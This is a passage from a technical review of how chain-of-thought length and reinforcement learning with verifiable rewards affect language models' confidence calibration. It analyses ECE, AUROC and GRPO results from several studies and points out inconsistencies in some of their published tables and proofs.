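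As with Models A and B, the confident-error rate falls while the confident share of errors rises, here from 60% to 80%. We can't tell from the 7-point increase whether o3-mini's confident-error rate rose or fell. It may well have fallen on GPQA, because the total number of errors fell, but it probably rose on SimpleQA, because few errors disappeared and confidence went up.

The selection also can't show whether confidence rose only on wrong answers. If it rose by 7 points on right answers too, longer thinking would have made o3-mini more confident in general, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions that the model got right at every level would provide a comparison, although confidence on those may already be too close to 100% to rise by 7 points.

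Mei and colleagues did not test any standard models, so their results can't show whether reasoning models are more prone to this problem. They compare their models with the base version of GPT-4, which had a much lower ECE on MMLU. But OpenAI calculated that figure from answer-token probabilities, while Mei and colleagues used stated confidence, so the difference could come from the measure as much as from the models.

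### Step-by-step answers from standard models

Standard models show a similar effect when a prompt makes them reason before answering. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven standard models more than 15,000 MMLU questions. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. The researchers then recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose.

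All seven models gave their chosen letter a higher average probability after reasoning. Accuracy rose too, which could justify some of the increase, but the probability rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Fu and colleagues also calculated ECE separately for questions where both prompts led to the same letter.

| Model | ECE, all questions, direct | ECE, all questions, step by step | ECE, same answer, direct | ECE, same answer, step by step |
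|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

On questions where a model gave the same answer under both prompts, its accuracy is identical, so any change in ECE must come from confidence. ECE rose on these questions for every model, which is the best evidence in the study that reasoning adds unjustified confidence. The increase was large for the two Llama models, which share the same text weights and so count as roughly one test, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. Over all questions, ECE fell for both OpenAI models because reasoning also corrected some wrong answers. GPT-4o's step-by-step answers were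 more accurate and slightly better calibrated overall.

Confidence rises more on wrong answers partly because right answers start closer to the 100% limit. Suppose reasoning raises a model's confidence from 95% to 99% on right answers and from 70% to 90% on wrong ones. That is a rise of 4 points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones. But the odds rise by a factor of about five for right answers (from 19:1 to 99:1) and about four for wrong ones, so by that measure reasoning gives right answers slightly more support. The 20-point rise still matters in practice because it could lift a wrong answer over a 90% threshold.

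The increase appeared in nearly all 57 subjects and was generally largest in the sciences. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often reduced it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably. This resembles the SimpleQA result, though the two studies use different measures of confidence and different kinds of model.

### Why an argument can raise confidence in its own conclusion

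Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own earlier output. After a chain of thought, the final answer is the conclusion of an argument the model has just written, and that argument usually points to one option. The model may then give that option a high probability because it follows from the text, even if the text is wrong.

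For answer-token probability, this can be written as a sum over all the chains the model might have produced:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain)

Suppose that six out of ten chains of thought lead to answer A and four lead to B, and that after each chain the model assigns 99% probability to the answer that chain reached. A researcher who reads the probability after a single chain will see 99% every time. But the model's overall probability of answering A is only about 60%, because it could have written a chain that led to B. This difference may help explain why Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence by sampling many chains, found that chain of thought could make models underconfident.

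A model that states its confidence in words could in principle allow for this. Bayes' rule gives the change in confidence that a chain would justify:

odds after the chain = odds before the chain × P(chain | answer is right) / P(chain | answer is wrong)

If a model would write an equally convincing argument for a right answer and a wrong one, the argument isn't evidence that the answer is right, and the model's confidence shouldn't change. If the chain of thought includes a real check, such as working out a sum by another method, a right answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one, so passing justifies higher confidence. Longer thinking should therefore improve calibration when the extra text checks the answer, and worsen it when the extra text only justifies the first guess.

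One example from Fu and colleagues doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. The model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning listed bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) as a symptom, which should have ruled it out, but the model chose it anyway. The choice was correct, and the model gave it a probability about 10 points higher than without reasoning. The reasoning hadn't supported the answer, so something else must have raised the probability. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. The difference was still informative, but a reader would probably treat both answers as near-certain.

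### Does a model lock in its first guess?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this explanation into a simple model. The language model first guesses an answer, then writes reasoning that depends on the guess, and then states a confidence that depends on how consistently the reasoning supports that guess. Each supporting statement makes the next one more likely, so a longer chain raises confidence, but the answer is right only if the first guess was right. They predict that some reasoning will improve calibration by correcting simple slips, but that further reasoning will make it worse.

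The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that the guess never changes and that confidence depends only on how well the text agrees with it. Real models do change their answers while reasoning, as Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge, so the question is how often the assumptions hold.

The experiment used 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back each night. Llama-3.1-8B, a standard model, answered under four prompts, ranging from one with no reasoning to one requesting that it explore several approaches and check its work. It then gave its confidence in a separate message. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds. The average confidence in the table is the sum of the two columns before it.

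| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. With heavy reasoning, that gap is 0.245, but the published ECE is 0.015. These values are the basis for Hiremath and Hiremath's main claim that calibration is worst with light reasoning.

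In the other columns, however, average confidence rose by about 3 points between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, while accuracy rose by 28 points, so the model's overconfidence (the gap between the two) halved. Only the step from light to medium reasoning looks like drift, because accuracy fell by 8 points while confidence rose by 1.

Even that step may be due to chance. Each prompt produced only about 40 to 50 usable answers, and with medium reasoning, the reported ECE had a standard deviation across seeds as large as its mean. The researchers could read both an answer and a confidence level from only 42% of all responses. If the model was more likely to leave out a number when it was unsure, the remaining answers would look too confident. The researchers also tested Llama-3.3-70B, but only without reasoning, so that test provides no evidence about longer thinking.

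A few individual answers show signs of lock-in. When asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, the smaller model wrongly answered yes with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. But accuracy was 28 points higher with heavy reasoning than with none, which suggests that the model abandoned a wrong first guess on a fair number of questions.

### Making a model continue after it has finished

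In earlier experiments, Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improves along a reasoning model's chain. They also tested whether it keeps improving if the model has to continue. When a model finished its chain, they added the word "Wait" and let it write more, then repeated this. The extra rounds did not reliably improve the Brier score on NonambigQA, and the researchers conclude that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

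This is compatible with the earlier result because the two experiments cover different parts of the chain. Cutting a chain short can remove the point at which the model considers and rejects another answer. A model that stops by itself has usually done most of its checking, so forcing it to continue may just make it repeat itself. The test also doesn't support a strong version of the lock-in theory, under which calibration should get steadily worse as the model keeps writing, but it covers only one set of factual questions.

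### Asking a fresh instance to find flaws

If models give too much weight to their own arguments, a second reader might help. Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning from Claude, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini to a fresh instance of the same model, with no memory of the first conversation, and asked how confident it was in the original answer. It could not change the answer. They tried three prompts on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA:

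- a neutral prompt to assess the answer
- a prompt to find flaws in the reasoning
- a prompt to find flaws without seeing the confidence the first instance had stated

The neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE and moved more answers above 85% confidence. The self-conditioning explanation would predict this, since the second instance also reads a one-sided argument before it judges the answer. The argument doesn't seem to be less persuasive when another instance wrote it.

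Asking for flaws lowered average ECE on all three tests, except on StrategyQA when the prompt also hid the earlier confidence. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA. It came from DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, while Claude became more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest this might be due to how Claude works internally, which they couldn't examine.

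It isn't clear that R1 and o3-mini found real flaws. A request for criticism may make a model less confident in everything, and this would lower ECE on SimpleQA even if the criticism were useless, because most answers there are wrong and the models started out far too confident. On an easier test, the same drop in confidence could make a model underconfident, which may explain the exception on StrategyQA. AUROC would be a better measure because, unlike ECE, it could show whether confidence fell further on wrong answers than on right ones.

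### Predicting how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the amount of thinking over a much wider range, from 0 to 24,576 tokens, but used "confidence" in a different sense. Scientists at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many of their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from IPCC reports without their labels and had it predict the labels. In a second test, they had it predict how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies the evidence that various substances cause cancer.

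In these tests, a model counts as overconfident if it rates the scientific evidence as stronger than the experts did. It could do this even with low confidence in its rating, and the researchers did not ask how confident it was. So the results can't show whether Gemini made more errors while highly confident in its answers.

On the climate statements, Gemini's average rating was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, it was 15.6% too high without thinking and 35.6% too high with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so the early gain could easily be due to chance.

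Lacombe and colleagues conclude that overconfidence worsens with longer thinking, but the increases they quote come from the first 2% of the range. A few hundred tokens may be enough to argue for a statement but too few to question it. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.283 for GPT-4o, a standard model, so not all reasoning models overrate the evidence more than standard ones do.

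Web search had a much larger effect than thinking. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3% and reduced its bias from 0.066 to 0.030. However, the IPCC publishes its reports online with the label printed after each statement, so the model may have found the answers there.

### More recent models with adjustable effort

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models estimated 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They gave each estimate a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Nine reasoning models answered at different levels of effort, and two standard models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, served as controls.

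Every range had a stated confidence of 95%, but the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The two standard models were also severely overconfident. Some of the misses may be due to unclear questions. One asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without defining the phrase, so a model could miss by interpreting it differently.

Across all the reasoning models combined, thinking for longer didn't significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value. But the ranges became wider relative to the estimates, so the models expressed less certainty, the opposite of what happened with o3-mini. Models may notice sources of error more easily when they estimate a number than when they recall a name, though the study didn't test this.

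The models answered different numbers of questions at each effort level, which weakens the comparison between levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its tokens before it could answer 88.8% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5%. At high effort, both answered everything. If they answered mainly the easier questions at low effort, the results understate the benefit of thinking for longer. GPT-5.2, which answered a similar share of questions at every level, became more accurate. Its median error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed.

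In a smaller test, Hobor and colleagues used statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources, so the models couldn't just look them up. Web search made the estimates worse overall. This makes it more likely that search helped so much in the climate test because the models found the labels.

In some of the newest open models, uncorrected answer-token probability still rises faster than accuracy as the reasoning chain gets longer, according to *ThinkJev* (2026), which covers Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-27B. Adjusting the temperature can correct this, but each chain length needs its own temperature. Even with separate corrections, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0.029 without thinking to 0.058 after a full chain.

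In *General Decision Models*, by contrast, thinking lowered the same model's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.184 to 0.066. The temperature correction in *ThinkJev* had probably already removed most of the overconfidence from the answers without thinking, which left little for thinking to improve. ECE after thinking was around 0.06 in both papers, and whether it rose or fell depended mainly on its value without thinking.

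## What does rewarding only correct answers do to confidence?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for correct answers, whatever confidence it states. In controlled experiments on fairly small models, this training raised confidence or left it close to the maximum. On the kind of question used in training, accuracy often rose by more than confidence, so calibration could still improve. On other questions, accuracy barely changed, and calibration mostly stayed the same or got worse.

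### A reward that ignores confidence

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Under RLVR, its expected reward for guessing is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

whether it states 30% confidence or 100%. Saying that it doesn't know earns 0. A guess therefore beats an admission of ignorance even when its chance of being right is only 1%.

Damani and colleagues argue that rewarding only correct answers encourages "overconfident guessing". The reward directly encourages the guessing but not the overconfidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is p whatever confidence it states, so the reward neither inflates stated confidence nor corrects it when it is wrong. Any change in stated confidence must be a side effect of other changes during training. RLHF differs because, as Leng and colleagues found, its reward models give higher rewards to replies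 that state high confidence.

The incentive is more direct when researchers measure confidence by sampling a model's answer repeatedly. As in RLHF, the model earns the most reward by giving the better answer every time, even if it is only slightly better. Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model, and answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for 40. If the model always answers A, its measured confidence is 100%, but it is right only 60% of the time.

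### How GRPO concentrates probability

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of these experiments, gives attempt *i* an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, m is the average reward for the group of attempts at that question and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If three of eight attempts are right, m is 0.375 and s is 0.484, so each right attempt gets +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If seven are right, each right attempt gets +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

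A simplified example shows how this can make a model's outputs less varied. Suppose a model has only three possible outputs for a question and a separate adjustable score for each one. On average, a reward-based update changes each score in proportion to

probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

| Output | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one large update |
|---|---|---|---|
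| X | 1 | 50% | 74% |
| Y | 1 | 20% | 19% |
| Z | 0 | 30% | 7% |

X and Y are equally correct, but the model samples X more often, so X gets a push two and a half times as large. Y loses a little probability. The pushes shrink as Z disappears, so the model ends up with most, but not all, of its probability on X. Real models share weights across all their outputs, so they don't follow this pattern exactly, but training still reinforces a common correct output more often than a rare one.

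### Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and about 120 training steps. The model became nearly certain almost all the time. Its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

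To separate overconfidence from gains in accuracy, Ma and colleagues use positive calibration error, which has the same formula as ECE but includes only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and they conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. Their text says these figures are for AIME 2024, but they match the averages over five mathematics tests in the main results:

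| Measure | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Accuracy differs between the two halves of the table because the researchers used a different prompt to get stated confidence. ECE fell for both measures of confidence. Positive calibration error rose for token probability but fell for stated confidence, so the finding that RLVR increased overconfidence depends on using token probability as the measure.

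Positive calibration error adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet the table gives 0.362 for positive calibration error and 0.248 for ECE. Perhaps the researchers averaged over only the overconfident answers instead of all answers. If so, the increase could mean that fewer answers were overconfident, but by a wider margin. The average confidence doesn't fit the published ECE either. The trained model got 42.5% of answers right on AIME 2024, so an average confidence of 98% would make its ECE at least 0.55, but the published figure is 0.370. The rise in confidence is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

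AUROC fell more consistently, on all five tests for stated confidence and on four of them for token probability. After training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the fall may be specific to the mathematics run. In a separate run on coding problems, AUROC rose on all three tests, and the largest rise was from 0.659 to 0.788.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons and ECE fell in nine. Their results therefore don't show that RLVR usually raises ECE on the kind of problem it trains on.

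### Qwen2.5-7B after training on multi-step questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question comes with eight paragraphs, and answering it normally requires combining facts from two of them. The researchers removed one of those two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. It earned a reward when its answer exactly matched the reference answer and a small reward for following the required format, but none for stating accurate confidence.

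After training, the researchers tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other tests: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition problems). To measure its confidence, they added an unfinished sentence after its answer and had the model complete it with a number from 0 to 100.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
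|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

After training, the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. If a model always states 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. On HotpotQA, 37% of the trained model's answers were wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. Its ECE also matched its error rate to two decimal places on the other six tests. The published histogram for HotpotQA shows nearly all the answers between 90% and 100% confidence.

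ECE improved on HotpotQA only because accuracy did. On GPQA, accuracy was 39.5% both before and after training, so the rise in ECE from 0.51 to 0.60 reflects higher confidence. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an average confidence of about 90% before training and nearly 100% after it. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model had an ECE of only 0.09 because it got 90.8% of the questions right, and Damani and colleagues call this calibration deceptive.

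These figures also put limits on the three rates of confident error, here with a threshold of 90%:

| Rate | HotpotQA, base | HotpotQA, after RLVR | Other tests, base | Other tests, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident-error rate | at most 60% | about 37% | at most 47% | about 46% |
| Error rate among confident answers | roughly 50–60% | about 37% | roughly 40–47% | about 46% |
| Confident share of errors | unknown | nearly 100% | below 100% | nearly 100% |

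On HotpotQA, the confident-error rate fell if more than 61% of the base model's errors were above the 90% threshold, which is likely because its average confidence was about 93%. On the other tests, the number of errors hardly changed, so the rate can't have fallen by more than about half a point. It rose if even a few of the base model's errors were below 90%, and some probably were, because its average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 89%. The share of errors made with confidence above 90% rose to nearly 100%, so someone who checked only the answers below 90% would catch almost none of the trained model's mistakes.

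The base model's confidence was also unreliable. Annick Bricaud won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, but when asked who won, the base model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence and the trained model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence.

Part of the gain on HotpotQA may also come from answer format. In the Jerlov example, the base model answered in a full sentence, which can't exactly match a reference that is only a name. RLVR teaches a model to give the short form that the checker accepts. If the checker marked some of the base model's correct answers as wrong, the base model was less overconfident on HotpotQA than its ECE of 0.53 suggests.

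### The same training on other models

Damani and colleagues ran the same training on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which is a standard model, and on Qwen3-8B, which had already received reasoning training. The last column of this table is again the sum of accuracy and ECE.

| Model and test | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 | 93%, 100% |
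| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 | 93%, 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4%, 61.7% | 0.79, 0.38 | 95%, 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B, other tests | 47.8%, 50.8% | 0.48, 0.48 | 96%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1%, 62.7% | 0.34, 0.36 | 95%, 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, other tests | 62.8%, 65.5% | 0.28, 0.29 | 91%, 95% |

Estimated confidence rose in every row, but all three models were already very confident before training, so there was little room for it to rise. Outside HotpotQA, only Qwen2.5-7B became clearly worse calibrated. For OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B, small gains in accuracy roughly offset the added confidence. Qwen3-8B also got slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones on the other tests, with AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62.

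Another run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26. On five other tests, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but ECE also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49. This rise in ECE is better evidence of harm than the HotpotQA run, because higher accuracy should have lowered ECE.

After RLVR, the model's answer-token probabilities still held some information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, they were nearly as inflated as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72. Small differences between probabilities close to 1 still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, while the stated confidence didn't rank them at all.

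### Does the final token only copy the reasoning?

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with supervised training on the correct labels. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice common-sense questions and on deciding whether a message is safe. Each training set had only 500 examples. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B" or "unsafe". Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, for the largest model. The models trained on CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, and the other two tests were new to them.

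| Test | Before training | Supervised training | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest (safety) | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

RLVR lowered ECE for all three model sizes on all four tests, and supervised training lowered it further in every case. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute RLVR's improvement mostly to higher accuracy, and the numbers are consistent with this. For the largest model, estimated average confidence was 97% to 99% before RLVR and 99% to 100% after it. So the overconfidence here was present before RLVR and remained afterward.

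To find out why, they first sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models to see which attempts RLVR could reinforce. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answers had a decision token with a probability above 0.99. They conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because there are no calibrated attempts to reinforce. This lack of variety explains why confidence didn't fall by accident. But even with a range of confidence levels, the reward wouldn't have favored the calibrated attempts, since it depends only on whether the decision is right.

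Their next experiment tested why the probabilities are so high. Suppose a model reasons that a message is safe and then answers "safe" with a probability near 1. The researchers replaced its reasoning with text from a different message that the model had judged unsafe, and had it answer again. Between 92% and 100% of the decisions flipped to match the new reasoning, and the probability stayed near 1. If the decision token reflected the model's assessment of the original message, the conflict should have lowered that probability.

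So the decision token mostly copies a conclusion the reasoning has already reached, and its probability measures how clearly that reasoning points to an answer. Any real uncertainty is over which chain the model will write, as in the previous section's example of chains that lead to A or B.

The copying also complicates the comparison with supervised training. The supervised models answered without reasoning, so their decision token had no conclusion to copy. Their lower ECE could come from the cross-entropy loss, the missing chain of thought, or both. A fairer test would include the original models answering without reasoning.

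### Can overconfidence follow from the objective alone?

Ma and colleagues offer two proofs that correctness-only training leads to overconfidence. The training objective is the total probability the model puts on correct outputs:

J = Σ π(y), summed over all correct outputs y

where π(y) is the probability of output y. They claim that, unless training includes a term to keep outputs varied, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct output. Their own appendix shows that this is too strong. It derives that every distribution confined to correct outputs reaches the same maximum. In the earlier example, a model that always writes X has J = 1, and so does a model that writes X 70% of the time and Y 30%. Collapse onto one output is one optimum among many. GRPO may move towards it because of the way its updates work, but the objective doesn't require it.

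Collapse wouldn't amount to overconfidence anyway. X and Y might be different chains of thought with the same answer, in which case moving probability between them doesn't change the model's confidence in that answer. A model with J = 1 is also always right on the training questions, so complete certainty about them would be justified, and overconfidence could appear only on new questions. It might appear there because a model's probabilities change smoothly with its input, while correctness can change abruptly, as when changing one number in a problem changes the answer. This argument is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how similar two questions must be for the certainty to carry over, or how often the answer would then be wrong.

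The other proof concerns a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. The researchers compare the direction in which training should change the weights for each purpose. For an overconfident model, the overlap between the two directions is proportional to

−Cov(correctness, confidence)

where Cov is the covariance between being right and being confident, across the model's different outputs for the same question. A negative overlap means that a step towards one goal is a step away from the other. If right outputs tend to have higher confidence, making them more common raises average confidence, which is the opposite of what an overconfident model needs.

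The result depends on both assumptions. If the model is underconfident, the sign reverses and the two goals support each other. If confidence doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, the covariance is zero and there is no conflict. The proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, even though the accuracy step is meant to raise accuracy.

That last simplification matters a good deal. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training makes it right 60% of the time and changes nothing else, its average confidence rises to 86%, but the gap falls to 26 points. In general,

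rise in confidence = rise in accuracy × (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong)

and the difference in brackets can't be more than 1. Making right outputs more common therefore can't raise confidence by more than it raises accuracy, so it can't widen the gap. The proof may help explain why rewards that combine accuracy and calibration can be hard to balance, but it doesn't explain why correctness-only training made Qwen2.5-7B more confident on GPQA with no gain in accuracy.

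A more likely explanation is that RLVR changes what the model writes. In an example from Damani and colleagues, the supplied paragraphs never mention the nationality of Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born French actor. The base model noted that it had no direct information, inferred that he was Italian and stated 80% confidence. The model trained with RLVR wrote that he was American. Its responses on HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens. RLVR rewards expressing doubt only when it helps the model reach the right answer, and the confidence a model states depends partly on the doubts in its reasoning. When the researchers prompted the trained model to analyze its uncertainty first, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tests. So the missing doubts seem to be part of the problem, but not most of it.

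### How GRPO can spoil a reward for honest probabilities

Some overconfidence comes from the training algorithm rather than the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as whether an experiment will have a strong effect. Their models predicted the probability of the outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what actually happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best strategy is to state the true probability.

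They first simulated questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Then they trained Qwen3-4B on data from real experiments to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a group of other genes. They compared GRPO with two other algorithms. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the standard deviation, so the researchers also tested GRPO without that division.

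| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO trained the model to predict 99% whenever the true probability was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. Accuracy was about the same for all four algorithms, because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls.

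A group of two predictions shows how the division causes this. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and the model predicts 70% in one attempt and 90% in the other. Their rewards are:

| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome happens (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Outcome doesn't happen (30% of the time) | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 |

The honest 70% prediction earns a higher average reward because the 90% prediction is penalized heavily when the outcome doesn't happen. But in a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always gives +1 to the better attempt and −1 to the worse one, however far apart their rewards are. The 90% prediction gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training reinforces it. Larger groups preserve more information about the size of the losses,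 but the bias remains. When predictions cluster above 50%, rewards vary most if the outcome doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty for overconfidence the most.

This bias doesn't explain the results of ordinary RLVR, where the reward is 0 or 1 and contains no probability. With a fixed correct answer, the division changes how much each question counts, but it never ranks a wrong attempt above a right one. Damani and colleagues removed the division from their version of GRPO, and their RLVR model still ended up almost always certain. The bias is a problem mainly for training that rewards honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score, but they didn't train a model with that reward.

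### Why other comparisons favor reasoning models

In an April 2026 article on the work of Damani and colleagues, MIT News wrote that today's most capable reasoning models answer "with the same unshakable certainty, whether they're right or guessing". This claim goes well beyond the experiments, which used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also conflicts with Yoon and colleagues' finding that larger reasoning models were usually better calibrated than their standard counterparts.

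Both groups used TriviaQA. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had an ECE of 0.38 on it, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from the same Qwen2.5 family, had an ECE of 0.042 in Yoon and colleagues' main test. The models' accuracies were 62.2% and 72.7%, respectively, so the accuracy gap explains only a small part of the difference in ECE.

The difference in baselines doesn't explain much here. Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly, but Damani and colleagues had their base model reason first and then state its confidence as a number. Its ECE on TriviaQA was already 0.37, and RLVR barely changed it. The larger question is why reasoning training didn't improve calibration, as Yoon and colleagues' results might suggest it would.

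Model size may be part of the answer, since Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with the number of parameters. The training in this section's experiments was also much narrower, with between 500 and a few tens of thousands of questions from one or two kinds of task, and the models could earn their rewards with fairly short responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from the long reasoning chains of a much larger model, which include alternatives and corrections. Such checking often turns a wrong answer into a right one on hard mathematics problems, so keeping it can earn a model more reward under RLVR, but on HotpotQA, writing more about its doubts rarely gives a model a fact it lacks.

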